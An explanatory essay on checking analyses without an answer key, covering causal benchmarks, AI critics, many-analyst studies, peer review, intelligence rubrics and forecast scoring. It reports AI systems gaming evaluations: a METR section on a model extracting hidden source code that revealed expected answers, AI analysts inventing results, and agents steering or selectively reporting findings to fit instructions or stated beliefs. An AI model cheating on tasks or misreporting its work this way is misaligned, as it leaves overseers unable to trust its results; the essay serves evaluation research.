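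*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) automated this. The software generates a network of causes, a story describing it and a table of data, then gives an AI agent questions about causes and effects. The data can't support an answer to some of the questions, and on those the agent gets credit only for declining to answer. The memo's analyst would face such a question if the firm had changed its price and its payment provider on the same day for everyone and kept no card records.

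On tasks marked right or wrong, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 81.4%. Each model attempted these tasks three times, but there were only about 34 of them. Astra had no clear lead in numerical estimates, where several models had slightly lower average error scores. Recognising what can be determined from the data is a separate skill from estimating it accurately, and *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) scores the two separately on real data.

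A simulation can also validate a check that a firm then uses on real data. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Netflix uses to estimate effects without a randomised experiment. One part runs a standard analysis, and another, the critic, checks for warning signs, such as groups that are too different to compare. On 231 simulated datasets, the critic approved 192 estimates and rejected 39. The approved estimates were significantly closer to the truth.

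Netflix then used the system to study whether a new type of entertainment helped keep subscribers. The system's estimate was a quarter of what the same language model had produced without the system. The true answer is unknown, but the critic had found that people who tried the new entertainment early were very different from other subscribers. The simulations give some reason to prefer the smaller estimate.

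Chou and colleagues also tested the system against the result of a real experiment, a randomised study of job training in the United States in which the training raised average 1978 earnings by \$1,794. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys. A simple comparison of averages then made the training appear to lower earnings by \$15,205 or \$8,498, depending on the survey. The system's typical error was 52% with the first survey and 19% with the second. In 19 of 20 repetitions, the critic did not approve the estimate from the first survey.

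This is good evidence that the system can estimate an effect once somebody has identified the relevant factors, but weaker evidence that it would identify them itself. At Netflix, a person writes the analysis plan, and Chou and colleagues think people are better at choosing which factors to control for. The memo's analyst failed at that stage by never considering the payment provider. Simulations have a similar limitation because they contain only the causes their designers included.

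### Questions that experts can settle

Suppose a firm wants to know whether an AI critic would help its head of sales judge memos. It could choose questions that a specialist can answer and she can't, and have people like her answer them with and without the critic. If they get 60% right alone and 75% with the critic, and specialists get 95%, the critic has closed 15 points of the 35-point gap, or 43%.

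Researchers use this design to test methods of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In some debate experiments, two models that have read a text argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who hasn't. The story questions that Wen and colleagues gave to time-limited readers would suit such a test, since the readers often misjudged the answers and an aid could greatly improve their accuracy.

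The design measures whether an aid moves people towards the specialists' answers, and it depends on those answers being right. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is judging the combined strength of several pieces of evidence that share assumptions. They argue that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Debate's success on questions that specialists can settle doesn't rule out this failure.

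The answer key can also leave out the same thing as the report, as it would if the specialist who judged the memo had seen only the exit survey. The firm would do better to use old memos about questions it later settled with an experiment.

### Tracing citations and recomputing figures

A reader can check many individual claims in a report by comparing a citation with its source or recomputing a figure from the data. Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers on both tasks using research papers, but the same checks would work on an AI research report that gives its sources and data.

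The table shows the percentage of planted errors that three systems found. All three had essentially the same detailed instructions. Claude Code is a general-purpose agent that can run programs and download papers, and here it used the model Claude Opus 4.7.

| Field and system | Citations | Figures | Mathematics | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
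| Astrophysics, Claude Code | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 |
| Astrophysics, Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 |
| Machine learning, Claude Code | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| Machine learning, Skepthical | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 |

Skepthical's advantage on astrophysics citations probably comes from having to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have opened them too, but its records from the astrophysics test show that it never did. Opening the papers made no clear difference in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well.

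Detailed instructions also helped Claude Code find wrong figures in the astrophysics papers. With them, it wrote 21 programs to check the numbers and detected 91.1% of the wrong figures. When the researchers simply asked for a referee report, it wrote no such programs and detected 42.2%. A firm that wants these checks should therefore require them, as Proof-or-Stop does for code.

If an analysis passes the citation and arithmetic checks, its sources support the statements attached to them and its arithmetic is right. The memo would pass both checks. But a citation check doesn't look for evidence the analyst didn't cite, and an accurate citation can be irrelevant to the question.

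In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will carry checklists of properties that several AI models have verified, such as accurate facts, logical consistency, novelty and readability. But he notes that some properties depend on human judgement, while others depend on facts about the world and take more work to verify. Even if every tick is accurate, a checklist might therefore make readers too confident that the memo is right about the cause.

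### Changing the data and comparing conclusions

Metamorphic testing also works on an analyst who can repeat an analysis. The firm changes the data in a way that has a predictable effect on the conclusion, then asks for a new memo. The table applies this to the lost customers.

| Change to the data | What should happen to the memo | Fault that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Convert all prices from dollars to euros at a fixed rate | Same cause, same 8% | The conclusion depends on units |
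| Shuffle the customer records | Same cause, same 8% | The analyst relies on the first records |
| Include every customer twice | Still 8%, but 8,000 lost customers instead of 4,000 | The analyst confuses counts with rates |
| Move the price rise to July, after the losses | The price rise is no longer the cause | The analyst assumes a cause without checking dates |

At a rate of 0.92 euros to the dollar, a rise from \$20 to \$25 becomes a rise from €18.40 to €23. Both are rises of 25%, so the analyst has no reason to change the explanation. If the explanation does change, at least one of the two memos is wrong, and the firm knows this without knowing the true cause.

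An AI analyst can give different answers to the same question, so the firm should run each version several times. Suppose the analyst gives the price as the cause in 18 of 20 runs when the amounts are in dollars and in 11 of 20 when they are in euros. If the currency made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

Chou and colleagues used a similar test to check whether their language model was reciting the famous \$1,794 from memory. They resampled the job-training data, renamed the columns and changed the earnings of the trained people to alter the true effect. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change in the effect, whereas a model that was reciting would have kept answering \$1,794. Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names around the same causal problems and found that the results were stable.

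These tests measure whether conclusions respond to the data as they should, but an analyst who used only the dates and the exit survey could pass all four in the table and still overlook the rejected cards.

A more specific test could expose the omission. Suppose 3,000 customers had a rejected card and 2,750 of them left. If the firm removes those 3,000 from the data, the loss rate falls from 8% to 2.7%, or 1,250 of the other 47,000 customers. An analyst who still described losses as unusually high would fail the test. This wouldn't prove that the rejections caused the losses, because some customers who had already decided to leave may have cancelled their cards. The firm would also need some reason to try removing these customers.

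### Testing what a reader learns

Another approach is to test the report's readers. In the simplest version, evaluators ask them what the report contains, for example what share of customers left and what the analyst recommends. This measures clarity, so a clear report with the wrong explanation would do well.

Asking readers to predict facts that the memo doesn't state is a better test of the explanation. Researchers test explanations of AI models in a similar way, by checking whether people who have read an explanation can predict what the model will do next. The firm's records contain facts that the memo's readers haven't seen. Suppose 3,450 of the 30,000 customers who pay by card left, as did 550 of the 20,000 who pay by bank transfer. The loss rates are 11.5% and 2.75%, although both groups faced the same price rise. Someone who has read only the original memo has no reason to expect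 a difference and might predict 8% for each group. Someone who has read a memo about rejected cards would expect far higher losses among card payers.

Some people may already know the answers, so the firm should compare these readers with others who haven't seen any memo. It can then measure how much the memo improves predictions without relying on anyone's opinion of the memo. This measure resembles the peer-prediction score of Qiu and colleagues, except that the readers predict company records instead of another model's answer.

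The test can reveal an omission that nobody suspected if the firm chooses its questions at random. If there are 20 ways to divide customers, such as by region, age or payment method, a test that uses five of them has a 25% chance of including payment method. More questions would raise that chance, but only for causes that the firm has recorded. A memo could also improve predictions without being relevant, because the head of sales may learn a lot about which customers left but nothing that helps her decide what to do.

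### When the answer key is wrong

Building in an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, even for software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

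In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", although that name didn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed. It corresponds to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or about 16% of the full 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even so, a system that failed only those 82 would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Small improvements at that level could easily reflect something other than programming ability.

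GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve, possibly by drawing on memory. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that it had seen them in training. On one of the 31 problems, GPT-5.2's reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it meet a requirement missing from the description. A correct program could therefore fail because it didn't meet an unstated requirement, and a program could pass because the model remembered the requirement.

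OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

Even with sound tests, someone has to decide what counts as passing. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

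METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that METR designed only five of its 228 tasks to take 16 hours or more.

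A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model passes six of ten long tasks, four of them by cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the evaluator discards those four attempts. Only the 60% figure would put tasks of this length within the model's time horizon.

METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The scoring program can accurately record that a submission passed, but METR still has to judge whether the model solved the task within the rules.

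## Studies of analysts and reviewers given the same material

Most analyses have no answer key, so researchers can't score them the way METR tried to score its tasks. They can still give many experts the same material and measure how much the experts disagree. If two analysts give opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

### Human teams with one dataset

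*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect. In the median estimate, the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 11% lower odds to nearly three times the odds.

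This range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates fell between 2% and 48% higher odds, and the two largest were very imprecise. The highest had a 95% confidence interval from about a ninth to 79 times the odds.

Expertise didn't explain the spread. The nine most expert teams estimated a median of 39% higher odds, compared with 30% for the other teams, and estimates varied about as much in one group as in the other. The analysts also rated one another's plans before they knew the results. Plans without any low ratings led to a median estimate of 31% higher odds, compared with 28% for the other plans. The ratings might still have reflected the quality of the plans, but nobody could check this without knowing the true effect.

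In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans from 108 people and asked them nine yes/no questions about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research practices.

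In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. They catalogued each team's decisions to try to explain why results differed between teams. The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models with results. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and just over half were not significantly different from zero.

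Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. (The article gives the share in support as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.)

Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had faced, such as which survey question to use. These decisions and the researchers' characteristics left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs were significantly associated with the results. Participants also ranked descriptions of other teams' models, but the main article does not report whether the rankings predicted anything.

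The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Teams with similar numbers could therefore summarise them differently, partly because the organisers let each team decide what counted as support.

The finding about expertise is narrow, because most participants were already experienced. In the immigration study, 83% had taught data analysis. The results suggest that further expertise doesn't make experienced researchers' conclusions more alike, but they don't suggest that a novice would do as well. Expertise did matter in one study, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which examined a technique that measures brain activity with light.

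### AI analysts with one dataset

Studies with human teams are slow and rarely reveal how each team reached its answer. AI agents are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and they leave a record of each step. Their answers vary even when the instructions stay the same. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on data analysis and found differences between runs with identical settings.

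Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected 4,946 analyses by AI agents of three datasets, including the football records. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still differed in their conclusions, and on a question about television news and political opinions they differed even on the direction of the effect.

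Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but telling it to search hard for supporting evidence had a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor caught many of the aggressive analyses, which reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

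Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could be enough. They gave agents opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration affects support for welfare, and asked all of them to be rigorous. Agents with opposing views reported systematically different results. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views in an earlier study. (Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between beliefs and results, so the human evidence on this is mixed.)

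The two AI studies may differ because Miao's agents had more chances to be selective. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one model to report. In the first round, the agents' beliefs made almost no difference. The difference grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

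Miao and colleagues then asked reviewers whether each analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses, or 86%. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them, or 78%. The reviewers saw a summary with about as much detail as a typical publication, but not the 99 models the agent had left out.

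The paper concludes that the opposing results came from sound analyses. The reviews support this less strongly than the pass rates suggest, because the human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If it passed 86% of those 40, as it did of the full set, chance alone would also produce about 70% agreement at these pass rates. Miao and colleagues correct for chance differently and find moderate agreement.

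The researchers also repeated the immigration test after shuffling the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported different effects, though the gap was smaller. The correct effect was zero, so the gap came from the agents' choices, not the data.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. The estimates for trading volume differed almost entirely according to whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Agents that used dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that used shares found a fall of 4.6% a year.

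The agents then read written reviews from other AI agents. 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. After the agents next saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80–99% among those that had converged on the same kind of measure, but Gao and Xiao think this was mostly imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, so it is unlikely that the same argument persuaded both groups.

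### Two committees for the same papers

In peer review, experts judge quality rather than estimate a number. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021, they disagreed on 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

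The 23% disagreement rate sounds low because both committees rejected most papers. If each committee accepts about 23 of 100 papers and they disagree on 23, then the second committee rejects about 11.5 of the papers that the first accepts, which is half of them. The 2014 experiment had a similar result, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how it surprised some researchers.

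Rejections were more repeatable, since the second committee would also reject about 85% of the papers that the first rejected. But a committee choosing at random would reject 77% of them, so this is also only a modest improvement over chance.

A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that another committee would accept the same paper. The committees may still be able to recognise quality, since they have to turn gradual differences into a yes or no, and many papers may be close to the line. They may also agree on the best and worst papers. The experiments can't show which committee chose better, because that would require a later measure of the papers' worth.

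### Rating intelligence reports

Reviewers might agree more if they had a list of criteria. US intelligence agencies have had such a list since the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, include the list among the agencies' methods for correcting errors of human judgement.

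Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. A reader can check for all of these in the analyst's report. The directive also requires accurate judgements, which a reader usually can't assess until later events settle them.

*Better Together* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2019) tested how consistently people apply the criteria. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on the directive to score 64 reports about hypothetical intelligence problems. Even after training and practice with the same scale, the raters' individual scores had poor reliability, though their combined scores had good to excellent reliability. The paper recommends at least three raters per report, because real problems are harder than the ones in the study.

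A standard formula explains why groups do so much better. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

If the value for one rater is 0.4 (an invented figure), the formula gives 0.67 for three raters and 0.91 for fifteen. It assumes that the raters' individual errors are independent and so tend to cancel out.

Ratings are reliable if repeating them gives similar results, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. In the invented example below, two panels score four memos for soundness, and the firm later runs experiments to test whether each memo's explanation was right.

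| Memo | First panel's score | Second panel's score | Was the explanation right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | No |
| B | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 4 | No |
| D | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The panels' scores are very reliable, since they put the memos in the same order and never differ by more than a point. But both panels gave the memos with wrong explanations a higher average score, possibly because they were rating the writing. Without the last column, the firm would see the agreement but not this problem.

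Reliability still matters, because it limits validity. If raters' errors are random, the correlation between their scores and true quality can't exceed the square root of their reliability. The maximum is 0.63 for a single rater with a reliability of 0.4. It rises to 0.95 for the average score of fifteen such raters, but the actual correlation could still be zero. Marcoci and colleagues show that groups can apply the tradecraft criteria consistently. Testing whether reports that meet the criteria are more accurate is a separate task that requires records of later events.

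### Three explanations for disagreement

Experts might disagree because some of them are bad at the task, because the question is unclear, or because there are several reasonable ways to analyze the data. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the studies contain some evidence for each.

Mistakes clearly contribute to the spread in results. In the immigration study, some teams changed their results after the organisers found errors in their code, and the auditor in Bertran's study rejected a third of the AI analyses. But in both studies, much of the spread remained after these checks. Poor work is therefore only part of the explanation, unless the checks missed a lot of it.

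An unclear question explains part of the spread in the immigration study's results. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses, not one. The teams could choose between at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering matters as different as pensions and housing, and immigration could easily affect one and not another. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that hypotheses need careful specification, but say the study was meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers are given a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. The spread fairly reflects what happens when someone asks a loose question, but it is a poor measure of how much experts disagree about a precise one.

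The trading records are an even clearer case because "volume" can mean either the number of shares traded or their dollar value. If 100 shares trade at \$200 one year and 80 trade at \$500 in a later year, volume has fallen by 20% in shares but doubled in dollars, so neither group of agents necessarily made a mistake.

More precise questions reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Bertran's agents disagreed although they were all estimating the same quantity, and the effect of beliefs in Miao's study persisted when the researchers fixed the quantity in advance. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for the football data, which specified most of the analysis and not just the question, the estimates clustered around that team's result. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, are more optimistic, and argue that three avoidable pitfalls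 contributed to the variation in such studies.

The remaining disagreement seems to come from choices that competent people make differently. Calling these choices "defensible" can be misleading, because it means only that reviewers don't object to them, and they may still lead to wrong results. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, a study of another type of brain scan, found that different methods could lead to different results even on simulated data. A simulation has one true answer, so conflicting results can't all be right, even if each method looks reasonable.

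A firm could use this evidence to investigate its own disagreements. Suppose it asks ten analysts why it lost 8% of its customers, and six blame the price rise, three blame the payment provider and one blames the season. It should first rerun their calculations to find mistakes. It could then ask a more precise question, such as how many of the 4,000 lost customers would have stayed at the old price, and see whether the answers converge. If they don't, it could ask the analysts to exchange data and methods one step at a time, to find where their results diverge. It may learn that the three analysts who blame the payment provider simply opened the payment logs, which a vote among the ten would not have revealed.

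### What averaging repairs

Averaging works well on errors that differ from one rater to the next. Suppose that a memo deserves a score of 4 out of 10, but raters tend to give it 7 because none of them knows about the rejected cards. Individual ratings also vary around 7, with a standard deviation of 2. If $b$ is the shared error, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $k$ the number of raters, the average squared error of the group's score is

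$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

For one rater this is $9 + 4 = 13$, or a typical error of 3.6 points. For fifteen raters it is about 9.3, or a typical error of 3.0 points. Averaging fifteen raters nearly eliminates the second term, so their score is reliably close to 7, but that score is wrong, and adding more raters would make the firm more confident in it.

AI analysts may be especially likely to share errors. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, while 58% of the human teams in a similar study used a method based on relative changes, which no agent tried. The agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend method, so this isn't necessarily a blind spot. But if the trend method was the wrong choice, averaging the 150 estimates would not correct the error. Using models from different companies can help a little. In the same study, 87% of the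 agents running one Claude model chose one kind of measure for market efficiency, and all the agents running another chose a different kind.

Averaging also makes little sense when analysts have answered different questions. Averaging a 6.1% rise in dollars with a 4.6% fall in shares gives a 0.75% rise, which measures neither the change in dollars nor the change in shares.

An alternative to averaging the conclusions is to look at how they are distributed. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices that an analysis involves, another judges which options are valid, and a third runs the valid combinations. They applied it to ten published papers. The direction of the effect usually held, but in two papers no valid combination gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. Gao and Xiao caution against treating these results as verdicts, since the agents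 can make mistakes and researchers may disagree about which options are valid.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If only 2 of 100 plausible analyses attributed at least as many losses to the price rise as the memo does, its m-value would be 0.02, and the head of sales would have reason to ask how the analyst reached that figure. A low m-value is a useful warning of selective reporting, but it measures how unusual a claim is, not whether it is wrong. The correct explanation would look just as unusual if only 2 of the 100 analysts checked the payment logs needed to find it.

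## Records of later events, from forecasts to replications

If only 2 of 100 analysts check a firm's payment logs and conclude that it lost customers because of rejected cards, a vote won't show that they are right. But if those two predict that fewer customers will leave once the payment provider repairs its fault, and the other 98 predict no such drop, the firm can wait and see which prediction comes true. Checking predictions against later events is the strongest external check on an analysis, because nobody has to judge the text. But it needs many predictions to work well, and many of an analysis's claims never lead to a prediction that anyone can settle.

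### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes/no question it is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how a research agency of the US intelligence community used the score between 2011 and 2015 to compare five university teams on hundreds of questions, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea.

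Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If an event has probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Peer prediction also rewards honesty, but it compares a report with another judge's report, so judges can earn more by coordinating. With the Brier score, they would have to coordinate with the event.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. Good forecasters also discriminate, which means they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

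Suppose an analyst faces questions whose true probability is either 80% or 20%, and she correctly says which. Her expected Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$, compared with 0.25 for a colleague who always says 50%. But the less likely outcome still occurs on one question in five, and on those questions she scores 0.64, which is worse than her colleague's 0.25.

Her lead over him is therefore 0.21 with probability 0.8 and −0.39 with probability 0.2. The average lead is 0.09. The two values are 0.60 apart, so the standard deviation is $0.60\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}=0.24$, and the standard error after $n$ independent questions is $0.24/\sqrt{n}$. For the expected lead to reach two standard errors,

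$$0.09 \ge \frac{2 \times 0.24}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \left(\frac{0.48}{0.09}\right)^2 \approx 28.4.$$

That makes 29 questions. Even then, her measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance, and she would need about 58 questions for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. Smaller differences in skill take far more questions to detect. If her colleague also knew which way each question leaned but cautiously said 70% or 30%, the calculation that gave 29 questions would give 256.

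The questions must also be independent. If 29 predictions in a memo all depend on whether the price rise caused the losses, they amount to little more than one prediction. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that skill was consistent over time across more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people, but those forecasts concerned only 199 events.

### Intelligence forecasts

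Intelligence reports are much closer to the memo than tournament answers are, because analysts write them for people who have to make decisions. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from such reports. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reports that the forecasts came from two teams in a Canadian government secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa. Calibration and discrimination were very good, and discrimination was better among senior analysts than junior ones.

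Only some statements could be scored. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), an earlier report on this work, describes its sample as probabilistic forecasts for which outcome information was available. In one example from an article in Policy Options, analysts thought it "very unlikely", or 1/10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. In another, they thought that distrust was "almost certain", or 9/10, to prevent a partnership from becoming a stronger alliance. A researcher can find out whether the stronger alliance formed, but that outcome doesn't show whether distrust was the reason.

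In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the questions were hard. Fifty-nine percent of the forecasts were for less than six months ahead, and over half scored 0 or 0.01, which requires the forecaster to be almost certain and right. Experts rated the difficulty of each question only after the events, when many things look easier to predict.

Easy questions can make an ordinary forecaster look excellent. If events happen one time in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every time has an expected score of 0.09. That is better than the 0.16 of the skilled analyst above, even though this forecaster can't tell one case from another. The Canadian analysts could tell cases apart well, but their scores still aren't comparable with scores on harder questions. Tetlock and Mellers note that the best tournament teams got similar scores over similar time frames, and conclude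 that neither line of research shows how well calibrated analysts typically are.

Many statements are too vague to score. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) made up a typical example, in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but a new leadership raises the possibility of sharp shifts in either direction. This forecast would look right if nothing changed, if war broke out or if the country opened its economy. Tetlock and Mellers recommend the clairvoyance test, which a forecast passes if someone who sees the future could say whether it came true without asking what it meant.

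Vague probabilities also mislead readers. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". They had put the chance at about 30%, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Scoring wouldn't have helped with that plan, but an organisation that routinely scored its forecasts would have had to write down the 30%.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't proactively track their accuracy, and so don't know how accurate they are.

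### Judging a decision by one result

Without a long record, people tend to judge by the latest result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the result gave them no further reason to think the decision good or bad. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of the 1988 paper's five studies with 692 people instead of the original 20 and found outcome bias again.

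It is sometimes reasonable to learn from one result. Suppose half of a firm's analysts are right 80% of the time and the other half are guessing, so they are right 50% of the time. After one wrong forecast, the chance that its author is skilled falls from 50% to $0.2/(0.2+0.5)$, or 29%. That justifies some doubt, but firing everyone whose forecast was wrong would remove a fifth of the skilled analysts. Such firings are also much harder to justify when the manager has read the analysis and can see everything the analyst knew.

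Tetlock and Mellers describe how intelligence agencies react to criticism of single results. After critics blame an agency for missing an attack, it warns more readily. Other critics then blame it for the resulting false alarms, and it becomes more reluctant to warn. Both kinds of criticism change which errors the agency makes without improving its ability to tell real threats from false ones.

### Process or outcome

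An organisation can hold analysts accountable for how they work (process accountability) or only for how accurate they are (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers compare the two in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*.

The first argument for judging analysts by their process is fairness, because they can't control events. Outcome scores can also be manipulated. Managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, shifted shipments and payments between years to produce steady growth. An analyst could similarly improve her average score by adding easy questions. If she averages 0.16 on 20 hard questions and 0.01 on 80 trivial ones, her overall score is 0.04.

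Supporters of outcome accountability reply that procedures can turn into ritual. Analysts may focus on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, and reviewers who share the analysts' views may approve their work. A record of accuracy also protects a dissenter who turns out to be right, like the analyst who opened the payment logs while colleagues discussed the price. Tetlock and Mellers favour testing mixtures of the two systems in experiments, since theory can't settle which mixture is best. They also concede that no unbiased measure of good analysis exists for either system to reward.

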